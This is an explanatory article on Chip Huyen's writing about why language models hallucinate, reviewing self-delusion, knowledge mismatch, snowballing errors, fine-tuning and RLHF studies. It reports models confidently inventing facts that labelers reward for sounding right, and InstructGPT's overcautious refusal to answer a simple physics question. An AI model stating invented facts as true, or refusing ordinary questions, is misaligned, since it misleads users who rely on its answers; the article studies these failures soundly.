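# Chip Huyen on why language models hallucinate and how to reduce it

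## What does Chip Huyen say about hallucination?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Sometimes it cites a book or describes a product feature that does not exist, in the same fluent prose as the rest of its output. Engineers call this hallucination, and anyone who builds a product on a language model has to plan for it.

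Chip Huyen has been explaining hallucination since 2023 to people who build applications on models that somebody else trained. She calls herself a writer and computer scientist. She has worked on machine learning tools at NVIDIA, Snorkel AI and Netflix, founded and sold a company, and taught a Stanford course on machine learning systems. Her book for these builders, *AI Engineering*, was released by O'Reilly in December 2024. She mostly reports other people's work on hallucination. Her two main explanations are hypotheses from that work, and she ran none of the experiments behind them.

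### How a model comes by its answers

Both hypotheses depend on how developers train a model. Huyen described this training in a blog post on 2 May 2023. One of her examples is the prompt (the text a user gives the model) "How to make pizza".

A model works with tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the pizza prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. After "How to make pizza", the word "for" might get a fair probability, and so might a question mark, while "car" would get almost none. A full answer takes a few hundred of these picks.

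The probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers feed the model an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gets 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize the average penalty. Huyen estimated that developers in 2023 usually used trillions of tokens of text, and that one trillion tokens equals about 15 million books. Much of this text comes from the internet and includes clickbait and conspiracy theories. The penalty measures how well the model predicted the text, so a false sentence counts as much as a true one.

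Huyen calls a pretrained language model a "completion machine". She points out that it could complete "How to make pizza" with "for a family of six" or with further questions about ingredients and time, instead of a recipe.

To get recipes, developers use supervised finetuning. A labeler, someone paid to write example answers, writes a good reply to the pizza prompt. The model then trains on the pair with the same penalty as before, but only the reply's tokens count. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls this behavior cloning. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, 40 labelers wrote around 13,000 pairs. About 90% of the labelers had a college degree and more than a third had a master's, so they brought a lot of their own knowledge to the job.

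Example answers show what a plausible pizza recipe looks like. They don't show how good one recipe is next to another, and for that developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Labelers rarely agree on absolute scores, so they compare instead: recipe A is better than recipe B. If the reward model scores the winner s_w and the loser s_l, its penalty is

−log σ(s_w − s_l)

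where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Scoring the better recipe one point above the other costs about 0.31. Scoring it one point below costs about 1.31. Over hundreds of thousands of comparisons the reward model's scores come to line up with the labelers' preferences. But a comparison carries no reasons. A labeler may reject recipe B because it invents an ingredient or because its tone is curt, and the reward model gets the same data in both cases.

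The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model now writes its own pizza recipes, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards answers that score well. Unchecked, this would go wrong. The reward model has never seen most of the answers that are possible, and it will sometimes give a very high score to a bad one by mistake. OpenAI therefore charges the model for straying from its supervised version. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximize is

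RM(x, y) − β log [ P_RL(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x) ]

Here RM is the reward model's score, P_RL is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, P_SFT is the probability that the supervised version gives it, and β sets the weight of the penalty for straying from the supervised version. InstructGPT's objective has one more term, which keeps the model from getting worse at plain text completion.

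These later stages use few resources compared with pretraining, which took 98% of the computing and data for InstructGPT. Huyen describes them as unlocking abilities that the pretrained model already has but that users can't easily reach with a prompt.

### What she means by the word

Huyen wrote in May 2023 that hallucination "happens when an AI model makes stuff up", and she repeated the sentence that August. In *Understanding Foundation Models*, chapter 2 of her book, she defines it more formally as a response that is not grounded in facts.

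Either wording covers two kinds of error that researchers distinguish. Real Python, a site for programmers, calls them factuality errors and faithfulness errors. Factuality errors contradict checkable facts about the world, while faithfulness errors depart from the text that the user supplied. One of the InstructGPT training examples that Huyen reprints gives a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asks for a shopping list. If a model added garlic, which the recipe doesn't call for, it would be making a faithfulness error, even though garlic goes well with zucchini and the list would contain no false claim about cooking. If the model went on to say that zucchini grow underground, it would be making a factuality error. A model can also be faithful to its source and still be wrong, as when it copies a misprinted oven temperature.

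Huyen calls both "hallucination" and seldom says which she means. The distinction may not matter much to a product team, since customers complain about either, but it matters more for identifying causes. A missing fact could explain an invented date but not the garlic, because the whole recipe was in the prompt.

### From training to missing information

Huyen discusses hallucination near the end of the May 2023 post, after explaining RLHF, and presents "two hypotheses that I found". The first, published by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind in October 2021, holds that a model treats text it has generated itself as evidence about the world. This has since become known as self-delusion. The second, knowledge mismatch, holds that a model learns to make things up when it learns to imitate answers based on facts it lacks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, put this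 forward in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, and Huyen notes that Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, had written up the idea in December 2021.

She doesn't choose between them in that post, and she gives her own opinion mainly in asides. For example, Schulman's proposed fixes assume that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, which she calls "a big claim".

Huyen's *Open challenges in LLM research*, published three months later on 16 August 2023, does not mention the two hypotheses. It lists ten research directions and puts reducing and measuring hallucination first, though it would be easy to read too much into the ranking.

 

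She says that the first two items are probably the ones people talk about most, and that three others excite her more.

As evidence that hallucination matters in business, Huyen cites a recent panel with Dropbox, LangChain, Elastic and Anthropic, where it came up as the number one roadblock to companies' using language models in production. The panel was evidently an evening meetup at Dropbox's San Francisco office on 17 July 2023. The San Francisco Elastic User Group's announcement lists Drew Houston of Dropbox as host and four speakers: Huyen, then at her startup Claypot AI, and one each from LangChain, Elastic and Anthropic. The advertised subject was how to connect a language model to one's own data, which LangChain's and Elastic's software helps people do. The claim is therefore evidence of what a handful of well-placed people thought in the summer of 2023, but not of how common the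 view was across the industry.

In the same post, Huyen writes that building models for languages other than English should be fairly straightforward given time and money, but that hallucination will be much harder to solve because it is "just LLMs doing their probabilistic thing" (LLMs are large language models). She adds that hallucination is a feature for many creative uses.

In a post on sampling published on 16 January 2024, Huyen writes that the probabilistic nature of models "causes inconsistency and hallucinations". If a model gives Vietnamese cuisine a 70% chance of being the world's best and Italian 30%, she explains, it will answer "Vietnamese" 70% of the time and "Italian" the other 30%. She had gone through three months of customer support requests at a startup she advised, and a fifth of the questions came from users who did not understand this behavior or know how to work with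 it.

The cuisine example illustrates the first half of that claim but does little to explain the second. A model that switches between Vietnamese and Italian is inconsistent, but it hasn't made anything up, and Huyen doesn't separately explain in the post how an invented fact gets a high probability.

The book closes some of that gap. Chapter 2 still discusses hallucination as part of sampling, under the heading "The Probabilistic Nature of AI", but Huyen grants there that sampling alone does not sufficiently explain it. She brings back the two hypotheses from 2023 and presents them as complementary. They are compatible, since a model could learn from labelers to assert things it has no basis for and then treat its own assertions as fact. Huyen omits the qualification about sampling from *Chapter Summaries*, which she published in the book's GitHub repository. There she again attributes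 hallucinations simply to AI's probabilistic nature, as she did in January 2024.

In *Common pitfalls when building generative AI applications* (16 January 2025), a blog post published the month after the book, Huyen retells how a LinkedIn team took one month to reach 80% of the quality they wanted and four more to get past 95%. Their fast early progress led them to badly underestimate the remaining work, especially on hallucinations.

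By 2026, Huyen's emphasis had shifted to missing information. On 9 June she was the guest on the Super Data Science Podcast's *What's Left to Build When Software Is Free, with Chip Huyen* (2026), and told the host, Jon Krohn, that "one huge failure mode" is a model that lacks the information to answer the question and so makes something up. She added that models are "getting much better" at saying that they don't know, but that one without the right information is still more likely to hallucinate. She advised supplying that information through documents in the prompt or a web search. She gave no figures and spent about a minute on the subject in a long conversation about building applications. Still, her remarks mark a change from May 2023, when she described an instruction to answer "Sorry, I don't know" as something that some people were trying.

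Part of the shift is probably due to audience. The 2023 post describes how companies like OpenAI train their models, and both of its hypotheses came from researchers at such companies. An engineer who uses another company's model can't retrain it from scratch. Huyen told Krohn that even finetuning is usually a last resort, because a better base model comes out every two or three months. But engineers control what goes into the prompt, so missing information is the cause her readers can do the most about.

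Huyen's 2026 explanation still overlaps with the older idea of knowledge mismatch, since both are about facts that a model lacks. Knowledge mismatch occurs during training, when the labeler knows something that the model doesn't, whereas in 2026 Huyen is talking about what the model lacks when a user asks a question.

Her remark about improvement is harder to reconcile with the line from August 2023. Language models still pick their tokens by probability, as they did then. If they have become much better at answering "I don't know", hallucination can't come only from models "doing their probabilistic thing", and some of it must depend on what training has taught them to do when they don't know the answer.

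## Do models hallucinate because they treat their own output as fact?

A language model's answer involves chance only when the model samples the next token, and developers can remove nearly all of that chance with a setting. If chance explained hallucination, using this setting should make a model more truthful.

### What temperature can and can't do

The setting is called temperature. A model first computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. It divides each score by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. A token i with score x_i gets the probability

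p_i = e^(x_i / T) / Σ_j e^(x_j / T)

In her January 2024 post on sampling, Huyen applied this to a model with two possible outputs, A with a score of 1 and B with a score of 3. The model picks B 73% of the time at a temperature of 2, 88% at 1, and 98% at 0.5. Close to 0, it almost always picks B.

The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true. Suppose A is true and B is false. At a temperature of 1, a user gets the true answer about one time in eight, and at 0.5, about one time in fifty. Near 0, the user gets B every time and no longer sees the disagreement between repeated answers that might have been a warning. A low temperature helps only if the true answer already has the highest score.

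Two related settings, top-k and top-p sampling, have the same limit. Top-k restricts the choice to the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Both can exclude falsehoods the model gives a low probability, but not those it gives a high one.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is prime, at different temperatures. GPT-4 got 83.4% of them wrong at a temperature of 0 and 81.7% wrong at 0.9. ChatGPT got 60.1% and 58.5% wrong.

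Huyen concedes in the book that sampling alone doesn't fully explain hallucination. A model can sample only from options that already have some probability, and she asks how something that never appeared in the training data becomes one of them. Her example of the easier case is that a model may repeat the claim that all US presidents are aliens if someone's essay saying so gets into the training data. Self-delusion is one of her two explanations for the harder case, in which there was no such essay to copy.

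### Acting and observing

The hypothesis comes from work on models that imitate experts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) divides what such a model processes into observations and actions. Observations come from outside the model, like a user's question. Actions are what the model itself produces, such as each token of a language model's answer. The model can learn about the world from observations and from the effects of its actions, but not from the actions themselves.

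Take an invented case. Someone asks who a certain woman is, and the model holds it equally likely that she is an architect or a novelist. The people who wrote its training text knew the jobs of those they wrote about, and named the right one 99% of the time. If such a writer calls her an architect, the probability that she is one becomes

P(architect | "architect") = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

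Now suppose that the model sampled the word itself. It doesn't know her job, so it would have produced "architect" half the time whichever job she had. The right calculation is then

P(architect | do("architect")) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The "do" marks a causal intervention, meaning that somebody set the value without regard to the facts that would normally determine it. A model that has only learned to predict text uses the 99% calculation in both cases, because the word looks the same whoever wrote it, so it goes on to list her buildings. If it had treated the word as its own guess, it would still give "novelist" a probability of one half and might correct itself.

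The model makes this mistake only when the expert knew something it doesn't. Ortega and colleagues show this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that imitates the expert without that knowledge picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because in its training data whoever opened a box found the prize. If the model can see where the prize is, the two ways of calculating agree and no delusion arises.

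They also simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who knew which machine was best and played it 60% of the time. When the model took its own past plays as evidence, it got stuck on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. These six runs illustrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how often it occurs.

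Apart from that simulation, the case is mathematical. Ortega and colleagues prove that the two calculations can differ when there is a hidden fact. They extend the argument to language models in a few remarks but don't test one. Their opening example is an imagined conversation in which a fast-food AI keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer has twice told it otherwise. They also expect the effect to be small when the prompt reveals most of what is hidden. For example, "Who is the architect Zaha Hadid?" already states her job, which leaves little room for delusion about it.

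### The remedy, and how Huyen describes it

Ortega and colleagues propose to teach a model differently for observations and actions. For observations, they keep the usual penalty from pretraining and call this factual teaching. For actions, they use counterfactual teaching. The model samples its own word, say "architect", and then an expert who knows the truth reveals the word they would have used, say "novelist". The penalty depends on the probability the model gave to "novelist", but the text continues with "architect". With enough counterfactual teaching, the model learns what an informed person would write after the model's own guesses.

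The scheme needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, which recorded text can't do. If the model says "architect" when a recorded passage is about a novelist, the rest of the passage no longer fits, and another passage that begins with "architect" may be about somebody else. More data doesn't solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues leave open. This seriously limits the scheme for language models, since they learn mostly from recorded text. A chat model would also have to learn two versions of every token, one given and one generated, because nobody can tell in advance whether the user or the model will produce it.

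In one of her two summaries of the hypothesis, from May 2023, Huyen wrote that models hallucinate because they "lack the understanding of the cause and effect of their actions". The phrase comes from the DeepMind abstract, where it appears in quotation marks as a common perception that the researchers set out to explain. Huyen presented it as their finding, although she correctly reported their remedy, which is to treat generated text as a causal intervention.

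In the book, Huyen says instead that a model can't tell the data it is given from the data it generates. This is much closer to the mechanism, but it omits the hidden fact, and the confusion does no harm without it. She also says the DeepMind researchers showed that two techniques mitigate hallucinations: separating observations from actions, and including factual and counterfactual signals in the training data. In their paper these are one technique, in which the signals teach the model to separate observations from actions. The counterfactual signals have to come from an expert who responds to the model's own choices, so a developer can't simply add them to a dataset. "Showed" is also too strong, since nobody had tried the technique on a language model's hallucinations.

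### Errors that grow

Huyen gives two examples in the book. In the first, a model asked about her begins with "Chip Huyen is an architect" and builds on that. The second is a real output from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. Huyen showed it a bottle of shampoo and asked for the ingredients on the label. The model called the product milk, then included milk in the ingredients.

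This one example can't establish that the wrong product name caused the wrong ingredient. The model might have misread the label and come up with milk in both places as a result. To tell which happened, someone has to ask the model about the ingredients separately.

Zhang and colleagues did this with their 1,500 questions, split into three sets of 500. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The last listed twelve flights and asked whether they connected two cities. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and no in the other two. The researchers expected that the models could not work out these answers in the single step before the first word. Yet GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.4%. When that opening was wrong, the model then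 had to justify it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685.

In a new session, the researchers asked the same model about the false claim alone, for instance whether 13 divides 9677. Averaged over the three tasks, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 97% on flights to 37% on primes. The correct reply to the follow-up questions on primes and flights was "No", so a general tendency to answer "No" could have inflated the rates. Even so, the models often rejected their own false claims when asked about them alone, which suggests that missing knowledge doesn't explain every hallucination.

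The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that would be hard for these models to answer immediately. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the average error rate fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4, and both models got every senator question right. But GPT-4 could still recognize about 95% of the false claims in its remaining wrong answers, so an early mistake in the reasoning could also snowball into more false claims.

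Huyen treats snowballing as another name for self-delusion. The two ideas are compatible, because a person who begins with "No, 9677 is not prime" has usually worked out a factor already, so a model that takes its own "No" as evidence will predict that a factorization follows. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether models infer that a factor has already been found, and they suggest a simpler cause, which is that models train on text by people and then have to continue text that contains their own mistakes. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes instead that false text strengthens a learned association with a false answer. If so, a false premise from the user should have much the same effect as the model's own error.

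### Whose mistake is it?

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) offers one way to compare these accounts. It put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which this success rate falls when the error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%.

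Across 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length, the average was 64.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, it was 41.4%. So these models are less likely to correct errors in generated text than in given text, whereas Huyen's wording in the book implies that they treat the two alike. However, an error in the user's message also lets the model begin a fresh reply, so Tsui couldn't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the new turn.

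The training data suggest why. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of example answers for supervised finetuning. The median answer contained none in four ordinary collections, but the medians were 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A model that learns from polished answers therefore gets few examples of a reply that starts wrong and then recovers. This supports a narrower version of self-delusion than Huyen's, in which the model has learned that text in the answerer's position is nearly always right.

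Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76%. It is less clear why writing a token makes its error harder for the model to detect. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that earlier methods for improving self-correction don't formally explain this.

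Reasoning models are better at continuing correctly after a mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier replies to make a chosen share of them wrong. The larger that share, the worse the model did at turn 100, even though the researchers accepted any answer that correctly added the new number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Larger models were no less susceptible. Reasoning models were unaffected by the earlier mistakes.

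Sinha and colleagues suspect that when a history is full of errors, models trained to continue text treat more errors as the likely continuation. This can be read as self-delusion about the author, since a model's own mistakes are evidence that whoever is writing is careless. Length also matters, because accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a history with no errors. The difficulty of each step seems to matter too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models reliably kept a counter that went up by one each turn, although the same family of models had failed to keep running totals.

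Adding numbers is a favorable test for hallucination, though, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. A reasoning model can redo a sum, but thinking longer won't let it check an invented biography if it never learned the facts.

### Where the first error comes from

Self-delusion better explains how an error grows than how it starts, and even that growth may account for only a modest share of mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had made unprompted, in mathematics and in factual answers, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, far below the 67% and 87% in the snowballing experiment, which used claims that are easy to check one at a time. The models may not have known enough to correct some of the errors they missed, even if they had distrusted their own words.

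In the architect example, the model is undecided until it samples a job, and the delusion begins only afterwards. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the model names a job instead of saying that it doesn't know. It also doesn't explain GPT-4's false "No" about a prime number, which didn't follow an earlier error. The model probably got this wrong because it answered before doing the calculation.

Huyen divides her two hypotheses too neatly by training stage, assigning self-delusion to pretraining and knowledge mismatch to learning from labelers. Ortega and colleagues include behavior cloning among the methods their argument covers, and the blind spot that Tsui measured seems to come largely from the answers used in finetuning. Both hypotheses involve a model imitating someone who knew more than it does.

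## Does training on human answers teach models to make things up?

The knowledge mismatch hypothesis is that language models hallucinate because they are trained to imitate labelers who know more than the models do. Huyen takes it from John Schulman's talk, but Leo Gao described it earlier, in a December 2021 post.

### Imitating someone who knows more

Gao's post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, is about any model that learns by imitating people. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the statements it makes with 70% confidence are true. Gao argues that imitation instead gives a model the confidence of the person it imitates.

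Suppose labelers answer questions about when minor painters were born, and always know the year. For one painter, the model finds ten years equally likely. Since the labelers never write "I don't know", the model imitates them best by giving each year a probability of 10%, for an average penalty of −log 0.1, or 2.3. If it moved half of its probability to "I don't know", each year would get 5% and the penalty would rise to 3.0. Training therefore pushes the model to name a year confidently, and nine times in ten the year will be wrong.

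Gao expresses this in a formula. If x is the answer and h is the fact that the labeler knows and the model doesn't, then

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

The best imitation samples its answers from P(x). This gives the same result as guessing h from the model's own beliefs and then answering as though h were certain.

The opposite mismatch teaches a model to withhold what it knows. If a labeler writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, training makes the model more likely to say "I don't know" as well. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model.

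In theory, labelers could prevent both problems by putting everything they know into the prompt. Gao thinks this is impractical because people leave so much unsaid, and a labeler who forgets something gets no warning because the model guesses. A difference in skill can do the same harm as a missing fact. Gao's example is a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates but uses a calculator just as rarely. The same mismatch might explain why GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" to a question about a prime number.

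Schulman gave his version at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and finetuning as teaching it a function that reads answers from the graph. If the training question is "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the graph contains "Sci-Fi", the model learns to report a fact from its graph. If the question is what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called and the graph doesn't contain "Solo", the model learns to answer even when the fact is missing, although the answer in the example is correct. Schulman expected the problem to be worse for small models that train on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has learned many facts that they haven't.

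The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and limited it to questions that a model must answer from memory, which excludes fiction and summaries of a supplied text. He also noted that a model might just memorize the pair "Han Solo film" and "Solo", which would do no harm. The example is harmful if the model generalizes from it, as developers want it to. Some of his readers argued that if finetuning changes all of a model's internal numbers, it adds the new fact to the model's knowledge just as pretraining would, and doesn't teach the model to lie.

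### A controlled test

To test the hypothesis, researchers have to find out which facts a model already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. They asked it short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?", using ten different prompts for each question. For each prompt they collected one answer at a temperature of 0 and sixteen at 0.5, making 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They called a question Unknown if none of its 170 answers was right, and 36% of the questions were Unknown. A labeler can't practically do this while writing examples, and the results would apply to only one model.

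The researchers then finetuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. They stopped some runs early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked. They continued other runs for 50 passes, by which time the model answered every training question correctly. None of the test questions appeared in the training set, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pretraining.

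The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. When training stopped early, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes they did clear damage, which grew with their share of the data. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the set that is Known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is Unknown and learned)

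By this formula, a model that has learned a set of only Known examples scores about 44%, and one that has learned a set of only Unknown examples scores about 29%. Training on some types of question also affected accuracy on others. For instance, learning Unknown answers about where places are could lower accuracy on who founded a company, though the effect was less than half as large for types of question absent from training as for those included in it.

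The researchers also trained on one kind of example at a time. In the table, "well known" questions are those the original model always got right at a temperature of 0, and "partly known" questions are those it sometimes got right.

| Training examples | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known test questions, stopped early | Well-known test questions, 50 passes |
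|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Partly known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

These results are a partial answer to Goldberg's readers, because the model did worse on other questions even though it had learned every new fact by the end. But the results don't quite match Schulman's prediction. He described a model that answers when it doesn't know, whereas this model got questions wrong that it had been able to answer before. Gekhman and colleagues think it had learned to give answers without basing them on its knowledge, but it could also have forgotten some facts.

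*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a later study, supports the forgetting explanation. It taught a model invented facts, such as that "Bergadena", a name that sounds like a city, is in Greece. The model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had codes for names, such as Loc_fcfb42, there was no such effect, even with many new facts. This is hard to explain if the cause is a general habit of answering without knowledge, because a model should pick up that habit from codes as easily as from names. Penalizing changes in the model's output during finetuning reduced the damage, as did freezing some of its internal numbers when it didn't need to learn new facts.

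The practical advice is much the same under either explanation. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in long answers and in individual claims within training examples, so it isn't limited to short questions. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of models, matched their finetuning examples to what the models had learned in pretraining.

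Kang and colleagues (2024), whom Gekhman and colleagues also cite, provide evidence closer to Schulman's idea. A finetuned model tends to imitate the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data when it gets an unfamiliar question itself. If those answers are confident, the model will answer confidently, and if they are "I don't know", it should say that.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set that was half Unknown. With the original answers and early stopping, the model got 43% of the test questions right and 57% wrong. They then replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". The model trained on these answers attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36% of all the questions right, 22% wrong and 41% unanswered. The change reduced right answers by 7 percentage points and wrong answers by 35.

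### Rewarding "I don't know"

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Schulman argued that examples can teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that it needs reinforcement learning to find out when to do so. Suppose that developers give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and take away c points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

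p − c(1 − p)

which is greater than 0 only if p > c/(1 + c). When c is 0, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. When c is 1 the chance must exceed one half, and when c is 3 it must exceed three quarters. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering if c is 1, but loses 0.6 if c is 3. The model with ten possible birth years would stop guessing once c passed one ninth. In the Gekhman experiment, the model that had learned to abstain comes out ahead for any c above about 0.2.

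RLHF, as OpenAI practiced it, doesn't set c directly. Huyen pointed out in May 2023 that the reward model learns only from comparisons, which don't record how much better one answer is, or why. Labelers might consistently rank a right answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer, but that ranking is compatible with every positive value of c. The gap between two of the reward model's scores represents the log odds that a labeler will prefer one answer to the other. If 90% of labelers prefer answer A, the gap is log 9, or about 2.2, however much harm answer B could do.

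Labelers also make mistakes, and they may lack the information to check a claim. Schulman said that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". If a labeler can't tell that a birth year is invented, they will probably prefer it to "I don't know", so the model gets a higher reward for guessing than for abstaining.

Gao and Goldberg foresaw other difficulties. Gao noted that RLHF penalizes a model for straying from its supervised version, and that it penalizes improvements in calibration as much as any other change. Goldberg noted that a model that never says "I don't know" can never earn a reward for it, so developers need to start with some supervised examples. The model may then abstain too often. *TruthRL*, a training method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the reward idea directly by rewarding correct answers, penalizing false ones and accepting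 "I don't know" when the model is uncertain. It reduced wrong answers on several question-answering tests.

### Did RLHF make hallucination worse?

Huyen took from Schulman's talk that RLHF was supposed to help with hallucination, and objected that the InstructGPT paper "shows that RLHF actually made hallucination worse". One of Goldberg's readers raised the same objection. The paper is Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and Schulman is one of its authors. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a web page published with it, gives these averages over three sizes of model:

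| | GPT-3 | After supervised finetuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The paper puts the RLHF figure at 21%, perhaps because OpenAI trained more than one RLHF version. With either figure, Huyen is right that the rate was higher after RLHF than after supervised finetuning alone, but she leaves out that it was still about half the original model's rate or less.

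The first row covers only what OpenAI calls closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text, so it measures faithfulness errors like the garlic added to the zucchini recipe. Schulman's argument about missing facts doesn't apply to these errors, so the rise from 7.8% to 17.2% is weak evidence against him. But imitating human answers doesn't make every kind of hallucination more common, since it cut the rate in this row by about four fifths.

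TruthfulQA, in the second row, is somewhat more relevant because the model answers from memory. It tests whether a model repeats falsehoods that people commonly believe. Supervised finetuning lowered the score slightly and RLHF doubled it, as Schulman would expect. But a popular misconception differs from a missing fact because the wrong answer appears many times in the model's training data.

RLHF also made the models more willing to withhold an answer. When the prompt told them to say "I have no comment" if they were unsure, they tended to choose a truthful but uninformative reply over a confident falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this. But the RLHF models were sometimes too cautious. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because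 they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

### Guessing without labelers

GPT-3 made up information in 41% of those answers before any labeler had written an example for it, so labelers can't be the original cause. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) explains why pretraining alone produces errors. Some facts are arbitrary, such as who ate what, when and where. A model can't work them out from a rule, and if they aren't in its training data, it can't tell the true version from other plausible ones. A model that predicts text well will therefore produce some false versions, even under ideal conditions.

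This is close to Gao's argument, with the people who wrote the training text in place of the labelers. Those writers also knew the painters' birth years and seldom wrote "I don't know". Gao made the connection in 2021, when he described prompting GPT-3 as behavior cloning on a larger scale. Huyen's version is narrower than the post she credits because it ties the mismatch to labelers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, build on this idea and also explain why later training hasn't removed the errors. They compare a model's task to sorting statements into true and false, and argue that a pretrained model will make errors wherever it can't tell the two apart. Developers then tune models to do well on tests, most of which give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test c is 0, so a model should always guess. The researchers want to change how the established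 tests are scored, since adding separate tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

The argument about pretraining doesn't establish how often a finished product has to hallucinate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that later training can lower the rate, though it makes the model somewhat less calibrated. It also isn't clear that tests are the main reason guessing persists. If people prefer answers that sound right, as Schulman said, RLHF will reward guessing however leaderboards score it, and a chatbot that often says "I don't know" may lose users to one that doesn't.

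Another objection is commercial. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentator's review, says there is an enormous market for a chatbot that doesn't make things up, yet three years after ChatGPT the industry had reduced hallucinations only moderately. A company with so much to gain didn't have to wait for public tests to change, because it could penalize wrong answers in its own training.

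OpenAI's results from 2025 suggest that a large change was possible while the public tests stayed as they were. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page with the same title as the paper, compares two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

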